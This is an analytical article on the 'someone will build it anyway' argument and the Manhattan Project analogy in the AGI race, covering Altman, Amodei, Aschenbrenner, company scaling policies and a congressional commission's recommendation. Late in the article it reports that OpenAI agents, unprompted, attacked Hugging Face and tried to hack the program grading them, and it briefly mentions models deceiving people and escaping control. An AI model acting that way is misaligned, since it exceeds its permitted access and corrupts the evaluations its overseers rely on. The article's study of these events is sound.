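# Technological inevitability and the Manhattan Project analogy in arguments about the AI race

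## The two arguments and the history they draw on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. A few companies, most of them American, are trying to build it, and people often use two arguments to defend or attack that effort. The inevitability argument is that someone will develop AGI because it is possible and valuable, whatever any one company or government decides. The Manhattan Project analogy compares the work with the United States programme of 1942 to 1946 that made the first atomic bombs. The arguments are independent, but the same people often use both.

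Sam Altman used both arguments in an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman, who now heads OpenAI, was then president of Y Combinator (YC), a firm that funds start-ups. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from the court record. On whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, Altman wrote, "I think the answer is almost definitely not." If it was "going to happen anyway", he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether YC should "start a Manhattan Project for AI", and thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so people in the field. Under his proposal, a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, staff would earn start-up-style pay if the project worked, and the project would comply with and support regulation. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was "probably worth a conversation".

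The email is public because Musk later sued. His *First Amended Complaint* (2024) cites it as an exhibit but omits the word "anyway" from the quotation. Both Internal Tech Emails and Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* include the word, which matters because it makes the outcome independent of what Altman himself did. According to the complaint, Google bought DeepMind, then one of the most advanced AI companies, in 2014, after Musk had tried to stop the sale. The complaint also describes how Altman sent Musk a fuller plan a month after the first email, Musk agreed to it, and OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in December 2015. The lawsuit accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying that nonprofit purpose. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the claims in May 2026 after a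 jury found that Musk had filed too late.

### What the inevitability argument claims

In the May email Altman wrote only of "AI", which in a loose sense already existed, but by June he was writing of "the first general AI". A claim that more AI is coming is much easier to defend than a claim about AGI, and the companies do not agree on what AGI is. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), a study of United States Senate hearings, gives two company definitions. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Google defines it as AI that aims to mimic the cognitive abilities of the human brain. A system could meet OpenAI's definition without resembling a brain.

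Superintelligence is a stronger notion than AGI. It means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) points out that people often conflate the two. This confusion does more harm now than it did in 2015. According to La Nación's *Qué tienen en común la IA y el proyecto Manhattan*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed his audience to the era of AGI when he presented the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Anyone who accepts that AGI has arrived has no reason to argue about whether it will come, so the open question for them is superintelligence. La Nación adds that nobody knows how to test for superintelligence objectively.

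Altman's few lines skip several steps. Written out in full, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People can build AGI; no law of nature rules it out.
2. AGI would bring its owner so much wealth or power that several capable companies and states will try to build it.
3. No law, treaty or private agreement will hold all of them back.
4. So someone will build AGI, whatever any one company or government decides.
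5. It matters who gets there first, because some builders would handle AGI better than others.
6. We would handle it better than whoever would otherwise come first.
7. So we should build it, and try to be first.

The inevitability argument ends at line 4. The later lines depend on the replaceability argument, which goes from "someone else would build it" to "so my building it does little harm, or some good". A person can accept line 4 and still reject line 7, for instance because she thinks nobody yet knows how to build AGI safely, or that one more entrant would make all the others hurry.

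In his email, Altman asserts line 3 without giving a reason. On line 6, he says only that the builder should not be Google. Each entrant can believe line 6 about itself while doubting it about the others, and the line turned out to be hard to defend even inside OpenAI. In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of its founders, wrote to Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. In the same email, which Internal Tech Emails also prints, they warned that the company structure then under negotiation could give Musk himself "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

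The word "first" in lines 5 to 7 turns a research programme into a race, meaning a contest in which each side speeds up because it believes that being first matters and that others are close. Since this definition depends on what people believe, one side can race against a rival that is making little effort to compete.

"Inevitable" is also a slippery word. A person who calls AGI inevitable may be making any of four claims:

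- AGI will arrive eventually.
- AGI will arrive soon, say within ten years.
- AGI will arrive in a particular form, for example as very large models that a few private companies own and run.
- AGI will arrive whatever one given actor does.

The claim about "eventually" can be true while the other three are false. Suppose people first land on Mars in 2150, in a kind of ship no engineer has yet imagined, and only because one space agency kept paying for the work after everyone else had given up. Then "people will eventually reach Mars" is true today, but "people will reach Mars soon" is false, and so is any forecast that the ship will look like the rockets of the 2020s. It is also false that the landing would happen whatever that agency did, because without its money nobody would have gone.

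Line 4 needs the claim about one given actor, which is more plausible when more others are trying. Imagine five laboratories, each with an even chance of building AGI by some date, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent. If one laboratory quits, the chance falls only to about 94 per cent. If all five stop, it is zero, so the laboratories together might prevent what none could prevent alone. With two laboratories, one quitting lowers the chance from 75 per cent to 50. Real laboratories copy one another's results, so one quitting would probably slow the others too and make more difference than it does in the five-laboratory example. Altman went further in his email than line 4 requires, because he doubted that anyone could stop humanity as a whole.

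Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, divide the dispute in a similar way, between "transformationalists", who think that continued AI development will inevitably have a profound effect on society, and skeptics, who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. In their view, the two camps disagree less about the machines than about the history and future of technological change, specifically whether non-biological intelligence is possible, what time frame suits a prediction, and what path technical development takes. Those questions correspond loosely to "eventually", "soon" and "in a particular form". The claim about what happens if one actor abstains, by contrast, concerns rivals and governments, and answering every technical question about AGI would not necessarily settle it.

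Public writing about AI tends to slide from one of these claims to another. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines essays that Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published in 2024, and finds that both tell a story of human progress that makes AGI look historically inevitable. One example is Altman's account of how humanity learned to "melt sand", turn it into computer chips and end up with AI, which the paper reads as making a series of choices look like a natural process. That reading seems fair, but it fits less well with another line from the same essay, that the path ahead "is paved with compute, energy, and human will", because people can withhold their will.

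Separating the claims also helps explain statements that look contradictory. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in the same post he urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. Both can be true if superintelligence is coming soon on what he called the "default path" and the industry can leave that path.

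### The Manhattan Project

In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that research on uranium had made "extremely powerful bombs" conceivable, and that he believed Germany was supporting such work. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled fascism in Europe, helped him draft the letter. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history from the US Department of Energy, the economist Alexander Sachs brought it to the White House on 11 October. Roosevelt was noncommittal at first but changed his mind over breakfast the next day. He set up a committee to study uranium because he believed the United States could not risk Hitler alone having such a weapon. The Allies learned late in the war that the German programme had never come close to building one.

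Roosevelt gave the work to the Army in 1942. The Army named its programme the Manhattan District after its first headquarters, and it had more than 30 sites across the United States, Britain and Canada, according to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves commanded it, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the work went on. On 16 July the project tested a plutonium bomb, code-named Trinity, in the New Mexico desert. The next day Szilard and 69 other scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to bomb cities without warning, but it never reached him. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. Most Americans learned only then that the project existed. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch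 Plan, which failed, and at the end of that year the Army handed the programme to a civilian commission. The Soviet Union, with help from its spies, tested its own bomb in 1949.

The Manhattan Project is usually said to have cost about $2 billion. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work* puts spending at $2.2 billion by the end of the war and the workforce at 130,000 at its peak. Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* puts the cost at between $30 billion and $50 billion in today's money, depending on how it is converted, and notes that the B-29 bomber cost more, about $3 billion at the time. La Nación uses a figure of $36 billion for the project and calculates that the AI industry now spends that much every 19 days.

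### Three uses of the analogy

People who invoke this history use it as a model to copy, as a warning, or as an example of a mistaken comparison.

In his email, Altman treats the project as a model, but he borrowed little from it beyond gathering talent around one urgent goal. He had in mind about 50 researchers and a nonprofit, without army involvement or secrecy. Governments use the analogy to call for central direction by the state. The Trump administration has linked its AI programme, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project. In October 2026 Trump chose the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", and Il Giornale's *Trump, mossa strategica* likens that step to Roosevelt's 1942 decision to put the bomb under military command. This use of the analogy is hard to reconcile with the inevitability argument, because the timing of the bomb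 depended on one government's decision to pay for it.

Some who use the analogy as a warning focus on the scientists who built the bomb. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, published by Common Dreams, argues that the Manhattan Project shows scientists have considerable influence, and with it a moral and political responsibility. This comes close to denying line 4, at least for scientists acting together. Others draw a legal conclusion. On the day of Brockman's announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, with up to twenty years in prison for offenders. La Nación reports that they based the penalties on those for developing nuclear weapons without authorisation.

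Critics who call the comparison mistaken usually start with who is in charge. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* treats this as the decisive difference, because the United States government started the bomb project, oversaw all of it and understood the science, whereas private companies are building AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, blames nuclear analogies for steering AI policy off course. The historian Adam Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new 'Manhattan Project'"), the Arabic version of a Financial Times column, objects that the comparison is too comforting and makes the present danger look better managed than it is. He argues that it calls up brilliant scientists in the service of a war against fascism, when the leading figures in AI are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest.

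## The case that someone will build it anyway

In the summer of 2019, four years after his email to Musk and days after Microsoft had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, Altman made the inevitability argument over dinner with Cade Metz of the New York Times. In a later profile, which NZ Herald (2023) reprinted, Metz recalls that Altman compared OpenAI to the Manhattan Project, "the level of ambition we aspire to", and paraphrased Oppenheimer: "Technology happens because it is possible." The profile came out after ChatGPT, but Altman made the remark when talk of AGI still, as Metz puts it, "sounded like science fiction", so he was not defending a product already on sale.

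Altman's sentence covers only the first step of the argument, that people can build AGI. It gives no reason why anyone would want to, or why nobody would manage to prevent it. Metz also mentions that OpenAI's contracts with its investors let its board shut the technology down at any time. If Altman's sentence is true, that right protects the world less than it appears to, because shutting down OpenAI's systems would not affect anyone else's.

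Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies systems like ChatGPT, applied the argument to his own career when he left Google in May 2023. Fortune (2023) quotes him as taking comfort in "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". The Week's *Geoffrey Hinton* reports that when people used to ask Hinton why he worked on something dangerous, he would paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark about going ahead with whatever is "technically sweet". Oppenheimer made that remark in 1954 to the board that was deciding whether he could keep his security clearance. He said that when you see something technically sweet, you go ahead and do it and argue about what to do with it only after it works, and that this was how it had been with the atomic bomb.

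Hinton's "normal excuse" is the replaceability argument. "Technically sweet" describes a motive that would lead a scientist to go ahead whether or not anyone else was going to. A writer in the London Review of Books remembers Hinton once saying that he would have done his work anyway, whatever it led to, because the joy of discovery was too sweet. Other good researchers feel the same pull, which helps explain why there is usually someone else to do the work. But the writer took Hinton's answer as a hint that society should not rely on individuals to hold back, which supports having rules and does not justify building the technology.

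Hinton may also be a bad example of a replaceable person. In *Geoff Hinton Quits Google*, an online discussion of his resignation, one commenter objected that he is among the few people who cannot use the excuse that someone else would have done it. He and his students made one of the field's breakthroughs, and without them it might have come years later. AI could still be bound to arrive eventually, but one person's choice would have changed when. Whether this matters depends on what everybody else would have done with the extra years.

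### Amodei's argument of January 2026

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Amodei, gives the fullest version of this argument from the head of an AI company. By "powerful AI" he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies, which is a more demanding definition than most people give AGI. He thought it could be one or two years away, or considerably further. Most of the essay concerns what could go wrong, including AI systems that turn on people, terrorists with biological weapons, and dictators with unbreakable power. Near the end he explains why he does not conclude that the work should stop. He writes that the idea of "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology" is "fundamentally untenable".

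He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, little more than data and a great deal of computation, so its creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". He wrote, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." Even if every company in the democracies stopped or slowed, by agreement or by law, he argued that authoritarian countries would keep going. He could not see how anyone would persuade those countries to stop, because the technology is so valuable to an economy or an army and there is no way to enforce a deal.

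This is a much better argument than Altman's, because it covers the case in which companies stop together. Even if five laboratories all stopped, a sixth could still build AGI, and Amodei claims there will be a sixth in a country that no agreement reaches. He also explains why restraint fails even in the United States. AI could bring in trillions of dollars a year, and he reports that American policymakers had largely rejected even the simple measures Anthropic asked for.

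One of those measures is hard to reconcile with the word "untenable". Amodei wants democracies to deny authoritarian states advanced chips and the machines that make them. This would hold those states back for a few years, which the democracies could "spend" on building more carefully. In a footnote he rules out a longer delay, because the states would eventually make their own chips. So even in January he thought that governments could push the date back by years, at least for some countries, but he ruled out a large slowdown in the democracies while their rivals carried on.

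This argument is also in tension with the opening pages, where Amodei calls the belief that AI will inevitably destroy humanity "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The belief that nobody can slow AI could also be self-fulfilling. A government that holds it will not try to negotiate a treaty, and the lack of a treaty then looks like evidence that the government was right.

### The argument in company rules

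Both Anthropic and OpenAI have written a version of this reasoning into their safety policies. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was close to an unconditional promise. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that in practice this meant Anthropic would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

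Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and made the promise depend on what competitors do. Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

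An appendix sets out when Anthropic will delay. The commitments apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, in one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
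- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make strong arguments of this kind, it will delay as long as it needs to match their safety.

The appendix contains no promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation the replaceability argument describes. Anthropic also promises to delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so it may continue if it does not know how far along or how careful they are.

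Anthropic's policy puts some checks on this reasoning. It uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that a company's own systems add relatively little to the risks that other developers' systems pose anyway. If Anthropic relies partly on that argument while the risk across the industry is high, it must publish how it compares with its competitors, what good it expects to do by continuing, and what it has done to press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. The policy still allows the argument, but these rules make it harder to use and easier for outsiders to examine.

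People disagree about how much of a retreat this was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes "significant responsibility" for the change, points out that Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post also accepts that Anthropic is to blame for giving the impression that it had bound itself. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, though this is much weaker than a promise to pause. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, still lists the appendix on competitors.

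OpenAI's clause is older and narrower. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. When OpenAI announced the version of 15 April 2025, it wrote that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than its competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach, but in August Axios' *OpenAI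 to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting it.

Outsiders can check whether OpenAI's clause applies more easily than they can judge a "significant lead", because a release is public. The condition about overall risk repeats the replaceability argument that once one dangerous system is out, a second adds little danger. This is right for some dangers. If anyone can already get usable instructions for a weapon from one company's model, another model that gives the same instructions changes little. But the argument fails when each system is a separate hazard. If two systems each have an independent 10 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 19 per cent, nearly double the chance with one system.

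### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a careless developer is already building AGI, and a careful one is deciding whether to join. All the numbers here are invented.

- If the careful developer leads, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent.
- If the careless one leads, it is 30 per cent.
- If the careful developer joins, it has a 50 per cent chance of taking the lead.
- One more competitor makes everyone hurry, and this adds 5 percentage points to the risk whoever leads.

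If the careful developer stays out, the risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent. If it joins, it has an even chance of finishing first. The risk is 10 per cent if it does and 30 per cent if it doesn't, which averages 20 per cent, and the hurry of a race adds 5 points, making 25 per cent. So the developer should join, even though the system it hopes to build has a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe.

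The conclusion depends heavily on the hurry. Write *c* for the risk under the careful developer, *k* for the risk under the careless one, *q* for the chance that the careful one takes the lead, and *s* for the risk that its entry adds. Joining lowers the risk only if

*s* < *q*(*k* − *c*).

With these numbers, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 20, or 10 points. If one more competitor adds less than that to the risk, joining lowers the overall risk. If it adds 15 points, joining raises the risk from 30 per cent to 35, and the careful developer should stay out.

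If the hurry stays at 5 points, the conclusion also flips when the newcomer's chance of taking the lead drops below 25 per cent, or when its own risk is above 20 per cent. The second condition is more troubling for companies that call themselves careful, because anyone who thinks that nobody yet knows how to make AGI safe will put *c* close to *k*, and then a small amount of hurry makes joining a mistake. At *c* = 25, for example, joining gives a risk of 32.5 per cent.

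Defenders of joining can reply that the calculation leaves out influence. A careful company inside the race can do safety research that others copy, and can push for regulation with more authority than an outsider. Amodei calls the hoped-for result a "race to the top". If the newcomer's example reduced the careless developer's risk from 30 per cent to 24, joining would give a total risk of 22 per cent rather than 25. This strengthens the argument, but influence can also run the other way. The competitor clauses, for example, let a careful company loosen its promises in response to a careless company's conduct.

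### If every developer reasons this way

The obvious objection is that everyone can make the same calculation. Suppose several careful developers consider joining, each competitor has an equal chance of taking the lead, and each new competitor adds another 5 points of hurry.

| Careful developers in the race | Risk from whoever leads (%) | Added by hurry (points) | Total risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
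| 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 10 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 14 | 20 | 34 |

The first careful developer to join reduces the risk and the second raises it slightly. With three, the risk is back where it started, and with four it is higher than if none had joined. Yet each of the four, considering only itself and the careless developer, could have calculated that joining would cut the risk from 30 per cent to 25. Each would have made the same mistake of ignoring the other careful developers.

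The problem gets worse if developers disagree about who is careful. Suppose developer A is alone in the field and developer B is thinking of joining. Each puts the risk at 10 per cent under its own leadership and 30 per cent under the other's. B calculates that joining will lower the risk from 30 per cent to 25, while A calculates that B's arrival will raise it from 10 per cent to 25. An outsider who trusts both equally, and puts the risk under either at 20 per cent, expects it to rise to 25. Joining lowers the risk only by B's estimate, but B makes the decision. OpenAI was in roughly B's position in 2015, with Google as A.

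The usual reply is that all this may be true of the developers as a group, but no single developer decides for the group. Suppose that the race in the last row of the table is now so fierce that one departure would not slow the others at all. If one of the four careful developers quits, hurry still adds 20 points to the risk, and the careless developer is more likely to lead. Quitting alone therefore raises the total risk from 34 per cent to 35, although everyone would be safer if enough developers quit together.

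This reply is sound if the others would carry on at the same speed. If they relaxed a little, so that the hurry fell back to 15 points, one departure would lower the risk from 34 per cent to 30. Anthropic's statement that the least careful developers "would set the pace" assumes that they would not relax, which is a prediction that could be wrong. The reply is also strongest for a company thinking of leaving a crowded field, and much weaker for someone thinking of starting the world's second serious laboratory, because going from one competitor to two probably adds more hurry than going from six to seven. Altman was therefore using the argument when it was at its weakest, whereas companies that came later could point to a race that he had helped to start.

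Even where quitting alone is pointless, a developer can still offer to slow down if the others do. It loses little if they refuse, and if they accept, they all slow down, which none of them could bring about alone.

### Amodei in September 2026

By September Amodei was arguing for something close to that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He calls this pacing and distinguishes it from a halt. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm it. This is the first step in a three-step plan that starts with single companies and extends to governments.

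Amodei had been moving toward this position for some months. In June he wrote that the evidence of both AI's power and its risks had become "undeniable", and cited the danger to computer security that Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, had revealed. In July he signed an open letter on pacing from employees of leading AI companies. Anthropic's endorsement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, calls for tools to pace AI development deliberately so that society can prepare.

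Amodei gives two reasons for the change. The first, he writes, is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to build their next generation, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they also tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He considers the incident a warning to the whole industry because milder ones had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

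He thinks the pause that some people called for in 2023 "made little sense back then", because nobody had a good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world, and could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. He compares studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show the behaviour that worries him, so researchers can study it directly, and he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

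This is a good argument about laboratory research, but it works less well for the other benefit he claims for pacing, time for the public to deliberate about how to use AI. People could have used extra time for that in 2023 too, however weak the models were.

His complaint about 2023, that slowing down would have been useless, is also different from his argument in January that slowing down was impossible because others would carry on. The summer's events explain why he now thinks extra time is valuable. They don't explain why companies and states that would have ignored a slowdown in January would join one in September, although the Hugging Face attack may have frightened some of them too.

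He still worries about authoritarian states. He writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He wants democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones only "to the extent this is possible", with attention to how hard it would be to verify their compliance. He presents pacing as something American companies can do without giving up the United States' lead.

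That lead is the easiest way to reconcile the two essays. In January he thought chip controls could give the democracies a few years to proceed more cautiously, and in September he wanted to use a year or two of that time. Anthropic had argued in May that democracies held a "substantial lead in compute", the computing power that AI needs. If the lead is as long as Anthropic believes, companies in the democracies can slow down together and still finish first, so his old argument about authoritarian states no longer rules out a slowdown. If it is only a few months, the argument still holds, and the pacing he asks for would depend on an agreement with China that he doubts anyone can get.

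## The case for a national project to build AGI first

Amodei's plan for pacing depends on the United States keeping its lead over China. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner had argued that private companies could not keep that lead, because China would steal their work, and that the American government would therefore end up running the AGI project itself. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on how to control superintelligent systems. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), OpenAI fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he criticised its security in an internal memo. He then published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays, and founded an investment firm focused on AGI (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2024).

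### From trend lines to a state takeover

Aschenbrenner bases his forecast on trends in AI progress. In the outline reprinted in BMann Consulting's *Article*, he estimates that the computing power behind leading models grows about 3.2 times a year and that better algorithms contribute as much again, for a combined tenfold gain each year. He adds gains from "unhobbling", which means removing limits on how a model can use its abilities, for instance by letting a chatbot work as an agent. He writes that in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, models went from roughly the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student, and that another jump like that would make AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

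In *The Project*, the fourth part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that once AGI exists, perhaps a hundred million copies of it could do AI research and make a decade's progress in a year. He expects this to be under way by 2028 or 2029 and to produce superintelligence by 2030. Superintelligence would then determine which country had the military advantage. A lead of months could settle a war, and by the early 2030s the whole American arsenal would probably be obsolete. China would see this too and would probably have a "formidable" AGI effort.

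Aschenbrenner also thinks no private company can protect its models from a determined Chinese intelligence service, and that this alone makes a government project necessary. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that within 12 to 24 months American laboratories would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party.

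Aschenbrenner has two further reasons for wanting the state in charge. The first is that a chief executive who controlled superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He would rather trust courts, elections and a military chain of command that have lasted for centuries than company boards that "collapsed the first time they were tested". The second is that the West might want to "spend some of our lead" on making superintelligence safe, but competing companies would find it hard to slow down together.

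The last point addresses a problem in the previous section's invented example, in which four careful developers racing a careless one produced a 34 per cent risk of catastrophe, including 20 points from hurry. If the four merge and keep their combined four-in-five chance of taking the lead, the risk from whoever leads stays at 14 per cent, but hurry adds only 5 points. The total falls to 19 per cent, provided the careless developer carries on as before. If that developer is a foreign state that sees the merger as a threat and speeds up, the improvement shrinks, and it disappears once the extra hurry adds 15 points of risk.

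Aschenbrenner imagines something like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and the state. He does not think the government needs to nationalise anything. The companies would "voluntarily" merge their efforts, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. In a footnote he points out that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and advises against repeating that secrecy. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. But he signs off with "See you in the desert, friends," and borrows far more from the original project than Altman did in 2015.

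He expected the mood in Washington to turn "somber" around 2026 or 2027 and the project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. He based this partly on the Covid pandemic, when the United States went within weeks from dismissing the threat to shutting down and spending more than a tenth of its GDP. He also drew on the slow start of the bomb project, when Enrico Fermi, one of its leading physicists, waited months for $6,000 of research money.

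He insists that all this is "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that the project is inevitable whether or not it turns out well. But he also bases advice on this forecast, arguing that if a government project is inevitable, "earlier seems better" because officials would have time to improve security and build a working organisation. *Situational Awareness* contains two inevitability arguments, one about the technology and one about the government's response, and a reader can accept the first without the second.

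Critics dispute different steps of the argument. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argues that the 2027 date rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts that AGI could come that quickly and matter that much to armies, but denies that a state takeover follows. *Against Aschenbrenner* calls Aschenbrenner's essay "performative" rather than "descriptive", arguing that treating AI as a matter of national security makes the dangerous world he describes more likely.

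The second objection looks right to me only in part, because Aschenbrenner has left himself so much room.

A government can buy the weapons it wants from companies like Boeing without taking them over. But Aschenbrenner counts a Boeing-style arrangement as a version of his project, which makes his forecast easier to fulfil and less informative. A better test of the forecast is whether the labs merge, move to a secure site and receive trillions from Congress.

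### Chadwick in 1941

Aschenbrenner opens *Parting Thoughts*, the last chapter of *Situational Awareness*, with a recollection by James Chadwick, the Nobel Prize-winning British physicist who wrote a report on the atomic bomb for his government in 1941. Chadwick said he realised that spring that a bomb was not only possible but "inevitable". He expected other people to have the same ideas soon, and some country to act on them. He had nobody to talk to about it and began taking sleeping pills, which he was still taking every night 28 years later.

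This applies the inevitability argument to states, and it comes from someone who was right about the physics. It also suits the mood of the chapter, titled "What if we're right?" Aschenbrenner thinks perhaps a few hundred people understand what is coming, and that "there is no crack team coming to handle this". He credits Chadwick's report with finally spurring the Manhattan Project into action, and he presumably hoped his own essay would do the same for AGI.

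If Chadwick's report helped persuade the United States to build the bomb, his belief that some country would build one helped make it true. Germany never came close to building one, and the Soviet Union had help from spies. Some country might well have built a bomb eventually without the report, but Chadwick's recollection is not evidence of when.

### The forecast in October 2026

Much of what Aschenbrenner expected before a government takeover of AGI development has happened. He predicted that a frightening demonstration, possibly of AI "autonomously hacking critical systems," would change minds. OpenAI's agents carried out a mild version of this when they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's president has announced the era of AGI, and Trump has named a head for his Super Intelligence Force.

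The government takeover Aschenbrenner predicted has not happened. The leading companies are still private and competing, their researchers have not moved to a government site, and Congress has not approved trillions of dollars for a joint effort. Aschenbrenner called a government project "the only plausible response", but the alarm of 2026 also led to Amodei's call for pacing and the proposed ban on superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs until 2028, so it is too early to call it wrong.

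### The Commission's recommendation

The idea reached Congress less than six months after the essay. On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000 to study the national security effects of trade with China, published its *2024 Report to Congress*. The report's first recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners, from both parties, voted for the report as a whole.

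They defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, which would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equals people would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, which describes something close to superintelligence. The planners of a programme with a deadline and a budget would need to know which of the two to build.

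The commissioners made two specific requests:

- Congress should give the executive branch broad authority to sign contracts lasting several years, with funding for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies.
- The defense secretary should give items that AI depends on a "DX Rating", the highest priority in the system for defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

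The recommendation doesn't specify a sum, who would own or command the AGI, or how anyone would keep it under control. As written, it would pay private companies to go faster and give them priority for parts, which is much less than the Army did in 1942.

The Commission published little evidence that China was racing to build AGI. Its report runs to nearly 800 pages but mentions AGI only a few times, always in connection with the recommendation to race for it. The commissioners did document China's wish to dominate industries including AI, robotics, batteries and aviation, and The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes their view that the two countries are "neck and neck" in technology overall. But a country can want to lead the AI industry without trying to build AGI first. The commissioners also received classified briefings and may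 have known more than they published, but Congress and the public had little evidence for judging the Commission's most important recommendation.

### The Department of Energy and the Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy has a natural interest in the analogy because it traces its origins to the Manhattan Project and runs the national laboratories that grew out of the project. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) reports that in the months before July 2025 the department repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project and indicated it would use its powers to help such an effort succeed.

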